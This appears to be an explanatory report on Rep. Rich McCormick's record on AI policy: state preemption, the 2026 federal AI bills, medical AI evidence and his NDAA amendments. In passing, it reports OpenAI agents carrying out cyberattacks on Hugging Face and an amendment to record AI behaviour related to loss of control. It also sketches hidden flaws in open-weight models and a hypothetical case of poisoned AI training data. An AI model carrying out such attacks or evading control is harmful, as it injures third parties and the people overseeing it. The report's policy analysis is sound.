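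No public statement by McCormick on the order has turned up. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who had served with him on the Task Force, attacked it the same day. In a statement from his office, *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump's AI Order* (2025), Beyer predicted a "lawless Wild West" for AI companies and argued that the order probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states. He also thought that blocking state laws would make Congress less likely to act, the opposite of what McCormick expected. Beyer's worry is reasonable, since companies that face no state rules have less reason to ask for federal rules.

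McCormick visited the Georgia Capitol in late January 2026, a few weeks into the legislative session. He met the lieutenant governor and the House speaker and spoke on the Senate floor. His office wrote in *Congressman Rich McCormick Visits Georgia State Capitol* (2026) that they had discussed how "locally enforced policies can inform an effective federal framework." The announcement was about federal and state cooperation in general and did not mention AI, though the quoted phrase sounds close to his remark about fifty states.

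Georgia's legislators then passed two AI bills that spring. One requires health insurers to have a human make any decision to deny care. The other requires companion chatbots, which imitate friends or romantic partners, to disclose every three hours that they are not human, or every hour to minors. Both bills had Republican backing, and their supporters took care not to provoke Trump. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia lawmakers eye AI laws amid warnings from the White House* (2026) reported that state senator Kay Kirkpatrick, a retired surgeon, had checked the insurance bill with his administration. The chatbot law takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, which leaves Congress time to act first.

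Todd Jones, a Republican state representative from Cumming, agreed with McCormick that the country shouldn't have "a patchwork of 50 different rules." But he didn't think Georgia could count on Congress to move quickly. Jones's approach seems more practical than McCormick's because a delayed start date gives Congress the same chance to set a national rule and still gives Georgians some protection if Congress fails to.

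### The federal bills of 2026

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, the Task Force's former chairman, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most detailed attempt at a national standard, a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) listed transparency, audits and preemption among its main subjects. The draft would stop states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

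This preemption is much narrower than the one McCormick had defended. It would last three years instead of ten, and it applies to building models, so states could probably still regulate many uses of AI in hiring, lending and housing. It would also come with federal rules. Even so, Mollenkamp reported that Trahan had already faced significant opposition to the preemption clause.

The six members who released the draft included Scott Franklin, McCormick's partner on the AI Diffusion Rule letter, but not McCormick. *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that Franklin said the draft would build on the Task Force's work. No public comment by McCormick on the draft has turned up, so it is unclear what he thinks of its preemption, audits or three-year term.

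In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that it would require audits and transparency reports from the developers of the most advanced models. Developers would also have to report dangerous incidents to the government. It is unclear whether McCormick has cosponsored the bill.

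Two months later ten House members, led by Trahan and Beyer, urged House leaders to take up bills on AI oversight, security and transparency immediately. OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the members called recent incidents "warning shots before true catastrophes." The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) lists all ten members, and McCormick is not among them.

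Only three Republicans signed, so McCormick's absence was normal for his party and doesn't prove that he disagreed. But six of the ten signers had served with him on the Task Force, including Obernolte, Franklin and Ted Lieu. The former Task Force members most active on AI legislation were now pushing for federal rules. McCormick had told Georgia to wait for such rules, but he did not publicly join that effort.

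### Guardrails and severe risks

McCormick accepts that the country will need some federal limits on AI. At the GovExec event in May 2025, he said the nation would have to settle on its own guardrails and that they would change as people discovered unforeseen problems, but he did not propose any.

He came closest to specifics when discussing the Take It Down Act, which Trump had signed two days earlier. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. McCormick was not one of the two House members who voted against it. He told Nextgov/FCW that much in this area is "subjective" and that it is difficult to write laws a judge or jury can interpret properly, while respecting constitutional rights.

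That is a fair concern about a law on speech, but it applies less to the rules in the FRONTIER Act, where the question is whether a company carried out an audit or reported an incident. It also weakens his case for waiting, because juries would find vague words just as hard to interpret in a federal law as in a state one.

McCormick is more definite about international rules. When Jason Hsu, the Hudson host, raised China's plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, McCormick said that it would amount to "another United Nations for technology" and that the United States should never let China lead such an effort. He also said that any outside body that tried to regulate Americans would put them at a disadvantage. He would probably be skeptical of proposals to slow AI development, since they usually depend on some agreement between the United States and China.

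But that is an inference, because no public statement by McCormick has turned up on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or whether its development should slow down. Both questions became prominent in Congress in September 2026, after warnings from people in the AI industry. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus on a response, and Trump still opposed regulation.

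Several Republican senators dismissed the warnings. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Cruz said the companies seemed to be asking the government to protect them from new competitors. Ted Budd of North Carolina saw no need to slow down, "because China's not slowing down," but he wanted developers to put their engineering effort into safety. McCormick shares Cruz's worry about rules that favor big companies and Budd's worry about China, but it is unknown whether he shares their doubts about the danger.

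## AI in health care and in the armed forces, 2024 to 2026

McCormick, an emergency physician, thinks AI can make American health care cheaper and better if the government regulates it lightly, but he has said little about how AI would do this. His legislative work on AI since 2025 has dealt much more with the armed forces than with health care. His seat on the Armed Services Committee lets him write amendments in that area.

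### What the Task Force recommended for medicine

The House AI Task Force gave health care its own chapter in its December 2024 report. Members found that AI could reduce paperwork and speed up diagnosis and drug development. They also found that the lack of uniform standards for medical data and algorithms makes it hard for hospitals to share information. If one hospital records smoking as a code and another leaves it in a doctor's typed notes, a model built on the first hospital's records may miss it at the second.

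The Task Force asked Congress to encourage practices that make medical AI safe, transparent and effective, and to keep supporting research. It wanted incentives and guidance for managing risks once a tool is in use, including loss of privacy and worse results for some groups of patients. It also took up liability and payment, probably the hardest of these subjects to settle.

If a program reads a scan as normal, the doctor agrees, and the patient has a tumor, the patient might sue the doctor, the hospital or the developer. The Task Force supported developing liability standards for such cases but did not say who should pay. If doctors bear all the risk, they have good reason to recheck everything the program does, which uses up the time the program was supposed to save. If developers bear it, some small ones may leave the market.

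Medicare often pays doctors and hospitals for each service, so a hospital may earn nothing extra by using an AI tool that prevents a later illness. A separate fee for each use would help the tool spread, but it would also reward hospitals for using it on patients who don't need it. The Task Force called for suitable payment methods that don't stifle innovation, but left their design to others.

### Can AI cut a $5.7 trillion bill?

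McCormick said at the Hudson Institute in November 2025 that American health care costs $5.7 trillion a year and that AI could lower that cost while improving care, "as long as we keep our regulatory burden out of there." He added that American health care alone would be the third-largest economy in the world.

His figure is a little high but close. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that keeps the official accounts, counted $5.3 trillion for 2024, or 18% of the economy, and had projected about $5.6 trillion for 2025. His comparison is also correct, because only the United States and China have economies clearly larger than that.

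McCormick returned to the number later in the talk and asked what Americans get for the money. He complained that the country spends too little on developing technology because so much goes to Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid. He seems to see cheaper medicine partly as a way to pay for research, but he did not name a tool, a type of cost or a regulation that stands in the way.

In 2023 Nikhil Sahni, David Cutler and two colleagues estimated that hospitals, insurers and doctors could save 5 to 10% of US health spending within five years, without lowering quality, by using existing AI more widely. On McCormick's figure for total health spending, that would be $285 billion to $570 billion a year. The savings depend on widespread adoption, which is far from certain.

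Trials of note-writing tools, which listen to a visit and draft the doctor's note, have had more modest results. In a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a rival called Nabla, or work as usual. After two months, Nabla had cut the time doctors spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with doctors working as usual. DAX had cut it by 1.7%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

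A 9.5% saving on a note that takes five minutes is less than half a minute. Doctors used the tools in only about 30% of visits, so regular use might save more. The trial ended in January 2025, so newer versions may also be better. But saving doctors' time does not necessarily save the country money. The hospital has to pay for the software, and total spending goes up if doctors use the spare minutes to see more patients or if fuller notes justify higher bills. Patients might be better off, but that is a different benefit from the one McCormick promised.

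The best evidence for his claim comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI, in which a program scored each scan for risk and usually only high-risk scans got a second reader. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that AI screening detected 29% more cancers, with 44% fewer readings and no significant rise in false alarms. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always good. But a 2026 follow-up found that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76 in the ordinary group.

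Here AI both improved care and reduced work, as McCormick said it could. The savings would be smaller in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop.

The Swedish result also counts against his condition that regulators stay out. The program was regulated as a medical device in the European Union, McCormick's main example of overregulation. The note-writing tools mostly fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices, and they saved little time. The two trials tested very different products, so they can't show what regulation does in general, but they do show that a regulated tool can deliver the benefits he wants and that light regulation doesn't guarantee them.

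McCormick would have a better argument about software that changes often. If developers needed new clearance for every significant update, patients could be stuck with an older, worse version. The Food and Drug Administration partly dealt with this in December 2024 by issuing guidance that lets developers get planned updates approved in advance.

Some regulation matters because AI can cut costs. An insurer can save money quickly by refusing to pay for care, and software lets it review many requests at little expense. In January 2026 Medicare began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help screen requests for certain procedures. A human clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. The trial may stop some wasteful treatment, but because the companies receive a share of the money they save, they also have a reason to turn down care that patients need. At Hudson,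 McCormick did not say whether the burden he wants to avoid includes rules requiring human review, like the one Georgia later passed for health insurers.

No bill by McCormick on AI in medicine has turned up. Capitol Releases lists 25 of his press releases from October 2025 to June 2026. Several are about health or biology, covering the Medical Professional Access Act, the CLEAR LABELS Act and bills on biotechnology education and jobs, but no title mentions medical AI. An archive of press releases can miss a bill, and would probably miss many that he only cosponsored, but McCormick, as a doctor, would have good reason to publicize his own bill on this subject.

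### The Task Force on military AI

The Task Force begins its national security chapter with the view that AI is now critical to national security and that America's adversaries are putting it to military use. The members wanted Congress to watch closely how defense agencies use AI, support more AI training at the Defense Department, keep overseeing policy on autonomous weapons, and support international cooperation on military AI. These recommendations are mostly about oversight and leave specific rules to the Armed Services Committees.

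McCormick's own remarks on military technology focus more on how it is bought. At Hudson he complained that people worry more about where a part is made than about making it efficiently, and he said the country should "redo the way we do military contracts." He gave shipbuilding as an example, saying that the best American contract for naval vessels was about six months late and 150% over budget, and that the country had a lot to learn from South Korean yards.

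He also said that the government was "not investing in AI really" and relied on private companies. That is an exaggeration, because in July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But he is right that private companies spend far more on AI than the military does. He wants the government to develop technology with them without owning part of them. He criticized the government's 10% stake in Intel because it would give officials a reason to protect the company from smaller competitors.

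### The Army pilot

McCormick's main AI amendment to the fiscal 2027 NDAA fits this preference for commercial technology. It would have the Army spend three years testing data security posture management tools, which businesses already use to protect their data. These tools search an organization's computers for sensitive data, identify who can access it and flag anything exposed. The Army would use them on its AI systems, according to the amendment's text, which the House Armed Services Committee published in June 2026.

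In a hypothetical case, the Army uses AI to predict when helicopter gearboxes will fail. The system is trained on maintenance records, which also show where each unit is based. A contractor copies the records to another server for a test and forgets to delete them.

1. The tool scans the Army's storage and finds the forgotten copy.
2. It recognizes the unit locations and marks the file as sensitive.
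3. It checks permissions and finds that 300 accounts can read the file and 12 can change it, though only four people need it.
4. It alerts the security team, which removes the extra access.
5. It compares the copy with the original and finds that somebody has altered 50 records so that worn gearboxes look healthy.
6. The team restores the correct records before engineers use the copy to retrain the AI.

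Without the last two steps, the AI could learn to pass a dangerous gearbox as safe. To address this danger, the amendment would require the Army to judge how well the tools identify, limit and repair "any corruption or malicious manipulation" of an AI system's data or applications. The tools would help less if a mechanic had entered a wrong reading, because the original and the copy would match.

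The pilot is weak because the Army could meet its requirements by trying one product on one AI system. That would not show whether a competitor's product works better, or whether the same product would suit a very different system. The amendment requires the Army to train staff, assess costs and benefits, and consider wider use, but it sets no standard for success.

The pilot is also slow. The Army would have 90 days after the NDAA becomes law to start it, and the final report would be due 180 days after the three-year pilot ends. If the president signed the act at the end of December 2026, Congress might not get that report until September 2030. Lawmakers could learn something sooner from progress reports, which the Army would send within 120 days of starting the pilot and every year after that.

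### Open-weight models

McCormick's second AI amendment would require the Pentagon to brief the committee on open-weight models by March 15, 2027. Developers of these models release the weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, so that others can download and adjust them. The briefing would cover how the Pentagon uses these models, whether it plans to use more and how relevant it thinks they are to military work.

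Open-weight models appeal to the military because it can run them on its own computers, including in a secure building with no internet connection. It does not have to send secret information to an AI company, and the company cannot change or withdraw the model. The drawback is that Chinese companies make many of the best ones, and users who test a downloaded model for hidden flaws can't be sure of finding them all. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, offered an amendment in the same package that would have the Pentagon issue guidance on excluding and removing certain companies' AI. The amendment could limit which open-weight models the military may adopt.

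McCormick's request would only produce information. It would go in the report that accompanies the bill, not in the law itself. Agencies normally comply with such requests because the same committee writes their rules every year.

### The rest of the bill and its status

The committee put McCormick's two amendments in a package of more than 60 from its cyber and technology subcommittee. Many of the others concern AI:

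- Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted the military's reporting program for AI incidents to include worrying behavior related to control of the AI.
- George Whitesides, another California Democrat, wanted annual reports to give details of any AI incident that kills or injures a service member.
- Salud Carbajal, also a California Democrat, asked how the Pentagon will check that new code is secure as AI makes it faster to find and exploit flaws.
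- Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, asked for a plan to adopt AI that advises pilots without flying the aircraft.

Khanna's and Whitesides's amendments would probably do more than McCormick's to show whether military AI is dangerous in use. McCormick's pilot is about protecting AI systems from outsiders, while the other two amendments would also record cases in which the system itself behaves badly or hurts someone.

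Committees usually save such packages for amendments that both parties accept, so McCormick's two probably passed. *Congressman McCormick's Contributions To The Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), a list from his office, omits both. But that list covered amendments that directly benefit Georgia, such as money for counter-drone systems and small turbine engines made in the north of the state. It also included measures to support American-made prescription drugs and guard against drugs from adversary nations, so McCormick cares where some military supplies come from.

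The committee approved the whole bill, H.R. 8800, after nearly 14 hours of debate. McCormick's office gave the vote as 42 to 12, while the press reported 44 to 12. The bill would authorize $1.15 trillion for defense. The Army pilot was not yet law in early December 2026 because Congress was still working on the NDAA, and negotiators could drop or rewrite a House provision before the final vote.

### Who answers for an autonomous weapon?

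McCormick has made no known public statement on autonomous weapons or human control of force. At Hudson, he mentioned weapons mainly as technology to keep from China. The gap is notable for a Marine veteran on the Armed Services Committee, especially since the Task Force had asked Congress to keep monitoring the issue.

Current Pentagon policy requires that commanders and operators be able to use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not ban weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, though many of these need approval from senior officials before the military develops or fields them. The word "appropriate" is broad enough that one commander might approve each target, while another might approve an area and a time and let the weapon select and attack targets within those limits.

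Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who served on the Task Force with McCormick, offered an amendment in the same package as his. It would preserve human commanders' existing responsibility when the military uses force with autonomous or AI-enabled systems, and it includes procedures to identify the responsible commander or operator. If a drone struck the wrong building, investigators would know whose decision to examine, and the people involved would find it harder to blame the software. Jacobs also wanted the military to train people not to trust AI too much, since a human who approves every suggestion provides little control.

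Jackson offered a pilot program on "human authorization for consequential actions." Its text is about controlling access to computer systems and buildings, and it does not mention weapons.

### Cloud security and recovery from attacks

McCormick's latest security bill, the Common-Sense Cloud Security Act, affects AI only indirectly. He introduced it on October 26, 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. His office said the bill's new NIST standards would aim to protect sensitive data, prevent cyberattacks and secure critical infrastructure. He then promoted the bill in an op-ed in The Hill, which his office publicized on November 10.

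Better cloud security would help protect AI because many organizations run their models and store their data on rented computers. A well-behaved model offers little protection if an attacker steals a cloud administrator's password. But private companies generally follow NIST standards voluntarily, so the bill's effect would depend on whether federal agencies, large customers or later laws required the new standards.

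McCormick has also worked on recovery from cyberattacks. He and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the National Defense Data Resilience Act, which would set enforceable standards for recovering data across the federal government. The bill relies on "recovery time objectives," the longest an organization can accept being without a system, according to South Asian Herald's *Subramanyam, McCormick Introduce Bill to Strengthen Federal Cyber Data Recovery Standards*. If the limit for a hospital's records were four hours, a backup that took six hours to restore would not meet the standard, even if it saved every file.
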